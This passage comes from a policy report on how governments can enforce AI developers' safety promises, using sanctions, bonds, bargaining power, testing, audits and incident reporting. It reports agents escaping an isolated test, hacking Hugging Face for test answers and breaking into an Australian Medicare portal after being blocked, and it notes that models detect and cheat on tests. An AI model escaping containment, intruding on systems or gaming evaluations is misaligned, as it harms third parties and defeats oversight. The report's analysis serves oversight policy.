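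|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | $25bn | $0.39bn |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $12.5bn | $0.78bn |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | $13.9bn | $0.70bn |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $6.2bn | $1.58bn |
| 1 | 1 | $5bn | $1.95bn |

A $1.95 billion fine would not deter a breach worth $5 billion to the developer, even if the fine were certain. With the probabilities in the first row, the developer would expect to come out about $4.6 billion ahead.

A fine based on turnover also depends heavily on which year counts. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026), and three percent of that is about $138 million. By November 2026 the company was reporting a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026), and three percent of that would be about $2.4 billion. If the law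 uses the previous year's turnover, a fast-growing developer pays a fine suited to a much smaller company.

Delay weakens a sanction further. If the developer gains its $5 billion now but pays the sanction five years later, and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the $25 billion in the first row rises to about $40 billion.

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too, because a developer has less reason to comply if the state may punish it anyway. Suppose a compliant developer in the first row has the same 50 percent chance of being investigated and, if investigated, a 10 percent chance of a mistaken penalty. Breaking the promise then raises its chance of punishment by 15 percentage points instead of 20, so the sanction has to reach about $33 billion.

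Becker's work suggests that a higher fine can cheaply make up for a low chance of detection. But a company cannot pay more than it has, a limit that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses for people and firms that cause accidents. Anthropic could probably pay $25 billion, since it held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. It might not be able to pay for a disaster. In its share filing, the company warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

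Polinsky and Shavell see an advantage in penalising a dangerous act itself, without waiting for harm, when a party's assets are limited. If an untested release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. No developer could pay $1 trillion afterwards, but a large one could pay a $10 billion fine for releasing the model untested. This is a good reason to penalise breaches of duties such as test access and reporting.

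### When the state would punish

The state chooses q, but perhaps not in advance. Suppose a developer has broken a promise and the state could suspend its models. The state expects a suspension to gain it $3 billion by preventing future breaches, but to cost the hospitals, firms and defence agencies that use the models $4 billion, so it will probably not suspend them. A developer that knows this will treat q as close to zero, whatever the agreement allows. If another supplier could take over half the work, this loss would fall to $2 billion and the threat of suspension would become believable.

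A harsher sanction can deter less than its size suggests if the state is less likely to impose it. Polinsky and Shavell generally treat fines as costless to society because money only changes hands, whereas prison uses up resources. Suspending a widely used model is closer to prison in this respect, so the state may be reluctant to do it. Suppose the state would impose a $2 billion fine in 90 percent of detected cases, but a suspension costing the developer $20 billion in only 10 percent. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the developer expects to lose $0.9 billion from the fine and $1 billion from the suspension, so the suspension deters hardly any more even though it is ten times as large.

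A state does better with several sanctions of different sizes. It can impose a small one without much harm to itself. Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the breach also give a developer that has already broken one promise a reason not to do something worse. If a developer would lose its licence for either a late report or an untested release, then once its report is late, it has little left to lose by releasing the model untested.

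The state's calculation also omits benefits to other countries. If ten countries use the same developer's service and one suspends the developer, that country loses the service, but all ten gain if the developer then behaves better. Each country would therefore prefer that another suspend the developer, and a small country has the least reason to go first.

### What each side can withhold

The sanction does not have to be a fine. Each side controls things the other wants, and withholding them usually costs both sides something.

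| Who | What they can withhold | Main cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| State | Permits and power for a new site | Investment, jobs and tax revenue |
| State | Power to a running site | Services that depend on it, and the trust of other investors |
| State | Advanced chips, if it controls their export | Sales by its own chip companies |
| State | Government contracts | The service itself, unless a rival can supply it |
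| State | Access to its market | Products that its citizens and businesses use |
| Developer | Its latest models | Revenue, and possible retaliation |
| Developer | Access for government testers | Little, unless access is a condition of sale |
| Developer | New investment | Delay to its own expansion, unless another site is ready |

The value of power and permits can be roughly estimated in dollars. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. For the United States, they estimated that each year of delay before opening would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's total value, and a three-month delay would cost about $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, less than a year's delay.

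If these losses grow in proportion to size, the state would have to delay connecting about 4,500 megawatts by a year to impose a $25 billion sanction, or about 1,100 megawatts to impose one of $6.2 billion. This is a crude extrapolation from a 100-megawatt site, which is too small for training the most advanced models, and the three researchers call their conclusions tentative. Still, a government that controls a few very large connections has a stronger sanction than the $1.95 billion fine.

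Faster grid connection can also be a reward. By the same arithmetic, connecting a 1,000-megawatt site a year early would be worth about $5.5 billion to its owner, and it might cost the government little if the obstacle is slow paperwork. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster reviews for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. A government could make test access another way to qualify.

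The government has less leverage if the developer can build elsewhere. In the model, a one-year delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Within the United States, secretive searches for sites set states and localities against each other and reduce their leverage, according to Brookings' *turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity*. However, some governments may not want the investment. In April 2026 Maine's House of Representatives passed a bill to stop construction of large data centres until November 2027, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). A government can credibly threaten to refuse a permit when voters already want it refused.

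The compliance condition also applies to the state's promises. A developer will notice at once if a promised connection does not arrive, so the chance of detection is close to 1. It is uncertain whether the developer would retaliate. It could cut off test access with little harm to itself, but refusing to sell to the government would lose it revenue and could provoke a regulator it depends on.

### Instalments and posted bonds

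When a state releases a benefit in stages, it has less left to withhold after each release. Suppose a grid connection is worth $8 billion to a developer and the state provides it in four equal stages. Let p and q both be 0.9, and suppose the developer could gain $3 billion by breaking its promise at any time.

At the start, the threat of losing all four stages would deter a gain of up to $6.5 billion. After the state has completed two stages, the remaining $4 billion would deter a gain of up to $3.2 billion, which is just enough. After the third, the last stage would deter a gain of only up to $1.6 billion, so the developer would do better by breaking its promise.

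The state could make the last stage larger. In this example, at least $3.7 billion must remain undelivered for as long as the developer has duties to perform. But a larger last stage gives the state more to gain by withholding it, and by then the developer may have done most of what it promised. Indonesia had a similar problem when it waited for Norway's payment. For duties with no end date, the state needs to offer a recurring benefit, such as an annual licence or the prospect of another site.

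A developer can also pledge something of its own as security. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) reviews research on this practice and recounts an extreme example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper has something to reveal if the prisoner talks. Economists call such a pledge a "hostage", even when it is only money in an account. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983), which uses the term in its subtitle, distinguishes commitments that support an exchange from threats made to gain an advantage over a rival.

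In Raub's simple model, one party decides whether to trust another, which then decides whether to honour that trust. The second party can first post a hostage, which it loses only if it abuses the trust. The hostage deters abuse if it is worth more to that party than the gain from abuse (G in this report's notation). If that gain is $5 billion, the party must therefore post a bond of just over $5 billion.

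That result assumes that detection and forfeiture are certain. A bond can raise q because someone else already holds the money, so the state does not have to collect it. If the bond raises q from 0.4 to 0.9, and p stays at 0.5 because a bond does not affect it, the sum required falls from $25 billion to about $11 billion.

According to Raub, a hostage can have two further effects. It compensates the injured party for some of the damage if the money goes to them. Being willing to post it can also signal that a developer expects to keep its promise, since such a developer has less to fear from a large bond than one that expects to break its promise. But a developer could lose the bond through an accident or a mistaken finding, and its money is tied up while the bond is posted.

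According to a reader's note on Williamson's article, the argument works only if the holder would want to seize or return the hostage when the time came. This objection is serious for a state that depends on the developer, because it may prefer to return the bond after a breach. A state short of money may want to keep a bond the developer has not forfeited. An escrow agent with fixed instructions would reduce both risks, though someone would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

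An $11 billion bond would take about a tenth of the cash that Anthropic held in June 2026. The company also reported nearly $900 billion in spending commitments (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026), so it would probably resist tying up the money. Smaller developers could not post such a bond. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements can keep parties with few assets out of an activity even when excluding them is undesirable. The size of a fair bond would therefore depend on how much the developer could gain from a breach, which should usually be less for a small company.

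### Does the host gain leverage once the data centre is built?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that bargaining power shifts over time from a foreign company to its host country, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before the company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine or a refinery, it cannot easily move it. The host may also develop local firms that could run the business. The host can then raise taxes, add conditions or even expropriate the company.

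Estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest why this could happen with data centres. Delaying the opening of a 100-megawatt site by a year costs its owner only about $550 million, because much of the revenue is postponed rather than lost. Once the site is running at full capacity, it earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year without power could cost more than $2 billion in sales. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first measures lost lifetime value and the second lost sales. But electricity accounts for less than 5 percent of revenue in the model, so an owner whose power was cut would save little to offset the lost sales.

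The evidence for Vernon's theory is strongest in oil and mining, where developing countries nationalised many foreign operations in the early 1970s. Even there, some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, also American, had no domestic allies and received nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving drilling rigs abroad, cancelling investments and getting the US government to intervene.

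In manufacturing, by contrast, Kobrin (1987) found no built-in tendency for the host country to gain power over time. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Kobrin concluded that where technology kept changing and companies operated as global networks, the bargain would become obsolete very slowly and the company's relative power might even grow. A study of Mexican car plants, cited by Eden and colleagues, found that the government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter its market and weaker after they had built ties with local suppliers and distributors.

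The AI industry has features of both mining and manufacturing. A data center's building and power connection stay where they are, as a mine does. But operators replace the chips and servers, which account for most of the investment, every three to six years. Each replacement is in effect a new decision to invest, so a host government that treats a developer badly may keep the building but lose the next generation of chips.

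Dependence on AI models probably shifts bargaining power from the government to the developer in some countries. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around one developer's model would find it hard to suspend that developer, and it would want each new version. Hosting a data centre doesn't necessarily create this dependence, because the data centre may mainly serve foreign customers and the models the host country relies on may run elsewhere. Vernon's logic still applies to the site if the host can switch models without much disruption, but otherwise the developer's leverage may grow every year. This is an inference from other industries, and Kobrin's evidence is a weak guide to AI because he judged bargaining power mainly by how much of each subsidiary the foreign parent owned.

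### A model of an AI race

A developer bargaining with a state is also competing with other developers for customers. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to study how this competition affects promises about safety. In this type of model, successful strategies spread because players tend to copy them.

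Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost of 1 and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. They share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. With a 50 percent chance of disaster, the paper's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

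| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both were safe. At this speed, the dilemma exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, safety spreads by itself. Below it, unsafe development is better for everyone in the model, because the faster progress outweighs the occasional loss.

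Han and colleagues compared two ways of punishing developers by slowing them down. A blanket sanction applies to any unsafe developer, while the voluntary system punishes only those that join a safety agreement and then break it. The sanction can come from an outside institution or from the other developer, which may slow itself down by punishing.

Voluntary commitments had an advantage at both low and intermediate risk. When risk was low and punishment was efficient, blanket sanctions suppressed risk-taking that was useful under the model's assumptions. Under the voluntary system, developers could openly decline to join and take those risks. At intermediate risk, commitments increased safety most clearly where punishment was inefficient. Members of the agreement acted safely only with other members, so an outsider could not exploit a safe rival and had less to gain by staying out. Where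 punishment was weak, some developers still joined and cheated.

The low-risk result is not a good reason for a government to leave non-signers alone. A 30 percent chance of disaster counts as low in the model because the 33 percent boundary comes from comparing the developers' own payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and the case for blanket rules would be much stronger.

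The model also leaves out the main difficulties of enforcement. It assumes that cheating on a commitment is detected and that the outside institution never weighs the cost of punishing it, so p and q, as used above, are both close to 1. An earlier version of the race, in *To regulate or not* (2019), includes a chance that unsafe players are discovered, but that chance is fixed and doesn't depend on the decisions of a government with its own interests. A later overview of the research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), acknowledges that the models allow only safe or unsafe behaviour, with nothing in between. It also reports that results can change depending on how competitors are connected.

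### A rival that has not signed

A promise costs a developer more to keep when a rival hasn't signed the agreement. Suppose that waiting thirty days for government tests costs a developer $1 billion in sales if all its competitors also wait, but $5 billion if one of them is free to release its model and take customers. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.4 in both cases, the sanction needed to keep the developer to its promise rises from $5 billion to $25 billion.

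In the race model, members respond to a non-signer by being unsafe too, which protects them commercially but does not protect the public. This response resembles Karnofsky's escape clause for developers with a close rival outside the scheme. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which members stay safe whatever the other player does, and found similar levels of safety overall. But in the example above, a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 0.6 per round, and a real developer in that position might not survive long enough for others to copy it.

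The rival can also change the state's willingness to punish. Eden and Molot point out in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* that when a second wave of foreign companies enters a country, the two-sided bargain becomes three-sided. If the newcomer can replace the signatory's services, the state loses less by suspending the signatory, so q rises. If the newcomer is a foreign competitor that the state distrusts, the state may protect the signatory even after a breach, so q falls.

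A state could apply the same duty to every developer that sells in its market, signatory or not. This would remove the rival's advantage there, but not in other markets, and a rival that does not need the market could leave. The state could instead reserve a benefit for signatories. Connecting a 1,000-megawatt site a year early, worth roughly $5.5 billion, would slightly outweigh the $5 billion that the developer loses by waiting for tests. That would make signing worthwhile, but it would not be enough to make the developer keep its word. Even if the state could still take away the whole benefit after a breach, the developer would expect to lose only $1.1 billion by breaking its promise if p and q remained at 0.5 and 0.4.

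## How can a government check a developer that knows more?

A government can check some of a developer's promises by testing its models and inspecting its records, but these methods seldom reveal a problem the developer has not noticed. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), show how long such problems can stay hidden and where reports of them get stuck.

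A government that knows less than a developer may face any of three problems:

- Hidden fact: the developer knows something and does not report it, such as a bad test result.
- Hidden act: the developer does something the government cannot see, such as training a model in a data centre it has not declared.
- Shared ignorance: neither of them knows, because nobody has looked or the available tests cannot tell.

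A government can use penalties for withholding information to get a developer to reveal what it knows, and inspections to find out what it has done. Problems that neither side knows about are harder to deal with, because a developer that expects to be punished for bad news has less reason to look for it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

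| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Responders find a serious compromise of an internal service, tighten controls and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
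| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's tools raise an alert about activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI learned of the intrusion only partly from its victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, but that alert concerned its internal systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. By then Hugging Face had been publicly discussing the break-in for four days.

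Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the signals that OpenAI staff saw in May and June and did not act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know at the time that agents were leaving each other messages, or why it mattered. A promise to report what "the company" knows therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a developer could keep the promise without reporting a growing problem that its engineers knew about.

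### The Medicare portal

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found that an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending and broke in after the site blocked its request for some data. It obtained non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. The Australian government described the impact as minor.

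The delay can be divided into three parts, based on documents that the government tabled in parliament in November and that Information Age summarised in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Period (Australian time) | Days | Who knew | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody | Live monitoring of agents |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI | A reporting deadline |
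| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, the agency that runs Medicare (from 11 September), Australia's signals intelligence agency (from 15 September) and one minister's advisers (from 17 September) | A staffed channel for urgent reports |

OpenAI sent its report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first read it almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

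A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have usefully cut the total from 92 days to 66, but most of the delay came before OpenAI had found anything to report. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models live during tests. He said this enabled it to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is the company's own account, and one quick notice does not show how many incidents the new monitoring misses.

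### Six ways to find out

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before training | The planned size, site and safety tests of a new model | Surprises during training, and models nobody declares | The developer |
| Government testing | What the supplied model can do | Models the government does not receive | The government |
| External audit | Whether controls exist and worked in the past | Anything outside the agreed scope | The developer |
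| Embedded evaluators | Decisions and problems as they arise | Meetings and systems closed to them | The developer, ideally through a public fee |
| Protected whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | What no employee knows or dares to report | The employee, in career risk, unless there is a reward |
| Incident deadlines | Incidents the developer has found | Undiscovered incidents, and those outside the legal definition | The developer, plus public staff to read the reports |

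### Disclosure before training

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer could tell its home government before training a major model, including the training dates, the amount of computation, the location of the data centre, the capabilities the developer expects, and which outsiders will test the model and for how long. A testing institute could then have staff ready and check afterwards whether the testers had received the promised time.

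Several of these figures can be checked against each other. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips over 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed on average, the site could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The declared run leaves about two thirds of that capacity unexplained. The chips may have been idle or serving customers, but the government can ask which, and because the developer does not write the site's electricity bills, it can check the answer against them.

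This method works poorly against hidden activity at an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had looked only for large sites. It could link 15.7 million chips to their owners. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips of an older Nvidia type, but may miss smaller ones. A developer's home government can do better than this because it can demand records from the developer, its landlord and its electricity supplier.

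### Government testing since 2024

Governments got access to unreleased models slowly. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. But Politico reported the following April that most leading developers had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute access before release. The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and warned that their time and resources had been limited.

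The arrangements have since produced useful results. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic credited both institutes with finding ways around its safeguards. In these cases both sides wanted the same thing, since no company wants to sell a product that criminals can hijack. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a finding threatened to delay a profitable release. Rost noted that a developer can end its cooperation with the UK institute.

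Australia's institute started with even less power. It had A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* explained before the institute opened. It appears to have played no part in the early response to the Medicare incident.

The agreements also tend to start too late. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If OpenAI had promised a government thirty days to test every model before release, as in the example at the start of this report, it could have kept that promise without the testers ever seeing this model. A better trigger would be an event inside the company, such as the first time a model above an agreed size runs with tools or a network connection.

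### Can testers trust what they see?

Models can often tell when they are being tested, as Rost's comparison showed. Anthropic's February 2026 safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

Test conditions can also affect a model's behaviour, whether or not the model recognises them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around its test. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A government that tested only the product might therefore have found little wrong with a model that was dangerous in the laboratory. It needs to test the model with and without those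 additions, and to confirm that both versions contain the model it was promised, because later training can change a model's behaviour greatly.

Models can also cheat on tests. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to their test, and a model that finds the answers gets a high score without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

Test results are more reliable as evidence of danger than of safety. If testers watch a model carry out an attack without help, they know it can do so, but a failed attempt may mean that they prompted it poorly or that the model performed below its ability. An agreement could reasonably impose safeguards after one confirmed dangerous result, but a clean result should expire after some months and should not replace monitoring of the model in use.

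### Auditors and resident evaluators

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. This is a strong result for an outside check, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings of May and June and the Medicare break-in.

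The auditors under the White House Accord will have the same weakness if each company chooses its own and sets the scope. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and made them subject to repeat checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than assessing a frontier model, so the gain might be smaller for AI audits, but a government could copy the payment system without understanding the models.

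An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months or years, and so depends less on a scope agreed in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant site. It recovers nearly all its costs from the industry through fees, and limits how long inspectors may stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to its staff. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors.

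With access to the monitoring alerts, such an evaluator could have questioned the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's test continue. To help a government, the evaluator also needs the right to report to it directly. An evaluator who may speak only to the company's managers would improve the company's decisions, perhaps considerably, but the government would know no more than before.

### Whistleblowers and deadlines

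OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in 29 days before the Australian government did, and any employee who knew could have told the government in that time. Few would have risked it without protection. Until May 2024, former staff who criticised OpenAI risked losing their shares under its exit agreements. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A government could also pay whistleblowers out of the penalties it collects from offenders, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in larger cases. Whistleblowing is less useful when the developer is also unaware of a problem, although an engineer may know of a warning that managers have ignored.

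SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of its definitions of such an incident involve physical injury or catastrophic risk, so the law would probably not have covered the Medicare portal even if the portal had been in California.

Australia is considering a broader rule. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. The recommendation on reporting asks the government only to "consider" making it mandatory and time-bound, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published text creates no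 duty and sets no start date. Press reports such as CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* nevertheless described immediate reporting as mandatory. The government has also promised a regulator with power to evaluate models and impose penalties, and had earlier said it hoped to pass legislation in early 2027.

### How the IMF treats false data

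The IMF has a similar problem, because borrowers supply most of the figures that determine whether they get paid. Its misreporting rules apply when a country has drawn money based on false information about a performance criterion or another condition, even if the error was innocent. The Managing Director notifies the government and reports to the Executive Board. The Board can waive the breach on much the same grounds as it waives a missed criterion. Otherwise it can ask the country to repay early, normally within 30 days. The rules cover payments made up to four years before the notification.

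A government that openly misses a criterion thus risks losing its next tranche, while a government that hides the failure also risks having to repay the last one. IMF members also have a treaty obligation to supply accurate data, and a persistent breach can end their access to IMF money. The obligation takes account of what a country can provide, so the IMF treats a weak statistics office differently from a dishonest ministry.

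Concealment can last for years, as it did in Mozambique. In 2013 and 2014 two state companies borrowed more than $1 billion with government guarantees that officials kept secret. The IMF kept reviewing the country's policies and approved a new loan of about $283 million in December 2015. Press reports exposed the debts in April 2016. The IMF stopped paying, and so did the donors that Mozambique had been scoring on whether they paid on time. An independent audit the next year could not account for about $500 million, partly because the companies did not hand over all the documents. Mozambique received emergency loans after a cyclone and during the pandemic, but no regular IMF programme until May 2022.

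In Senegal, the government that took office in 2024 announced that its predecessor had understated the country's debts. Senegal's Court of Auditors reported in February 2025 that central government debt had been 99.7 percent of GDP at the end of 2023, not the 74.4 percent previously reported. The former president, Macky Sall, denied wrongdoing. The IMF halted a programme of about $1.8 billion. When its staff ended a visit to Dakar in November 2025, the Board had not yet decided whether to waive the breaches or ask for repayment. The delay reflects an awkward choice, because demanding repayment would have punished the government that revealed the problem.

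The IMF's regular reviews uncovered neither case. Journalists exposed one and political rivals exposed the other, though the lenders had held records of the debts all along. Electricity suppliers, cloud companies and the victims of incidents hold the equivalent records on AI developers. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened within a day of comparing notes. A government that could require such comparisons might learn more than it would by sending the developer another questionnaire.

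### A heavier penalty for concealment

A similar rule could work for developers, if the penalties are large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has broken into a government system. If it reports this, it pays a $20 million fine and loses $180 million in sales through bad publicity. If it says nothing, there is a 40 percent chance that someone else finds out, and then it loses the same sales and pays a fine for concealment.

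Reporting an incident costs the developer $200 million. The expected cost of staying silent is 40 percent of the sum of the lost sales and the concealment fine, so silence costs more than reporting only if that fine exceeds $320 million. That is 16 times the fine for a reported incident, mostly because publicity about the incident reduces sales. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

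But a developer can also avoid looking for incidents. If it has no monitoring and an outsider discovers the incident, it has concealed nothing, so it pays the ordinary fine and loses the sales. With a 40 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss is $80 million. In this example the developer saves $120 million by remaining ignorant. A real developer also gains from finding faults early, but a rule that punishes only concealment would still reward it for weak monitoring.

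The remedy is a separate duty to monitor, with its own penalty. Here that penalty would have to add more than $300 million to the developer's loss when an outsider finds the incident first. A smaller penalty would be enough if inspectors checked the monitoring regularly, since they can see whether monitoring is in place without waiting for an incident. Australia is considering a similar measure, which would make it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

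Concealment is also hard to prove, because the government has to show who knew what and when. OpenAI's internal record of 12 August would be good evidence of that. A heavy penalty could discourage other developers from writing such records, so the law would also have to require them to keep logs and preserve alerts.

### Secrecy and security

Developers can reasonably object that the reports would contain trade secrets. Rivals can use training dates and computing budgets to work out when a product will appear and what it cost. Belfield recommends giving the full details only to the home government and publishing less. He also thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, since a developer must already have most of this information to plan its training. The IMF also protects private information, by not requiring members to supply data so detailed that it discloses the affairs of individuals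 or companies.

The security objection is more serious, because a government office that collected every developer's unrepaired weaknesses and data centre defences would attract spies. The Medicare incident began with a weak government website. A developer could instead send a short notice at once, saying which system was affected and how badly, and let officials inspect the technical details on its premises. Publication can wait until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Belfield is less worried about disclosing the location of large data centres, which is increasingly obvious from their size and power supply.

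A broad duty could also produce more reports than anyone can read. Australia took nine days to pass one e-mail to the right people, and thousands of minor notices would make such delays worse. A workable rule would require immediate notice only when an agent enters someone else's system or escapes its controls, and a quarterly summary of the rest.

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. While Australian officials were still investigating the Medicare breach, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to disclose it without mutual agreement. The government later published its review's recommendations but not the findings. A reporting duty should therefore also require the government to publish a summary by a set date or explain to an independent body why it cannot.

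## Which legal instruments could enforce a developer's promise?

A government that discovers a breach can enforce the promise only if a law covers it. Existing law covers some of a developer's promises, but usually only a government body can bring the case, and large penalties tend to come years after the breach. The table compares the main legal instruments.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Main remedies | How fast |
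|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign-investment agreement | The US government | Penalties, court orders, a new review of the investment | Agreement in months; in one large case, a penalty about three years after the breaches |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two states | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A court order; no stated penalty | Untested |
| State consumer and nuisance law | State attorneys general, and some injured parties | Court orders, penalties, surrender of profits | A suit in months, a judgment usually in years |
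| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order for a first offence | Often years |
| Consent order | The agency or court that issued it | Penalties for breaking the order | Quick to agree if the company settles |
| Government contract | The agency that buys; whistleblowers in fraud cases | Termination, damages | Weeks to terminate, years for fraud |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model | Largely untested |

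### Agreements on foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, has long made companies keep promises. It reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, and some smaller investments, for risks to national security. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress strengthened in 2007 and 2018. When the committee finds a risk, it can ask the president to block the deal or let the deal go ahead under a mitigation agreement. In such an agreement, the companies might promise to keep certain data in the United States.

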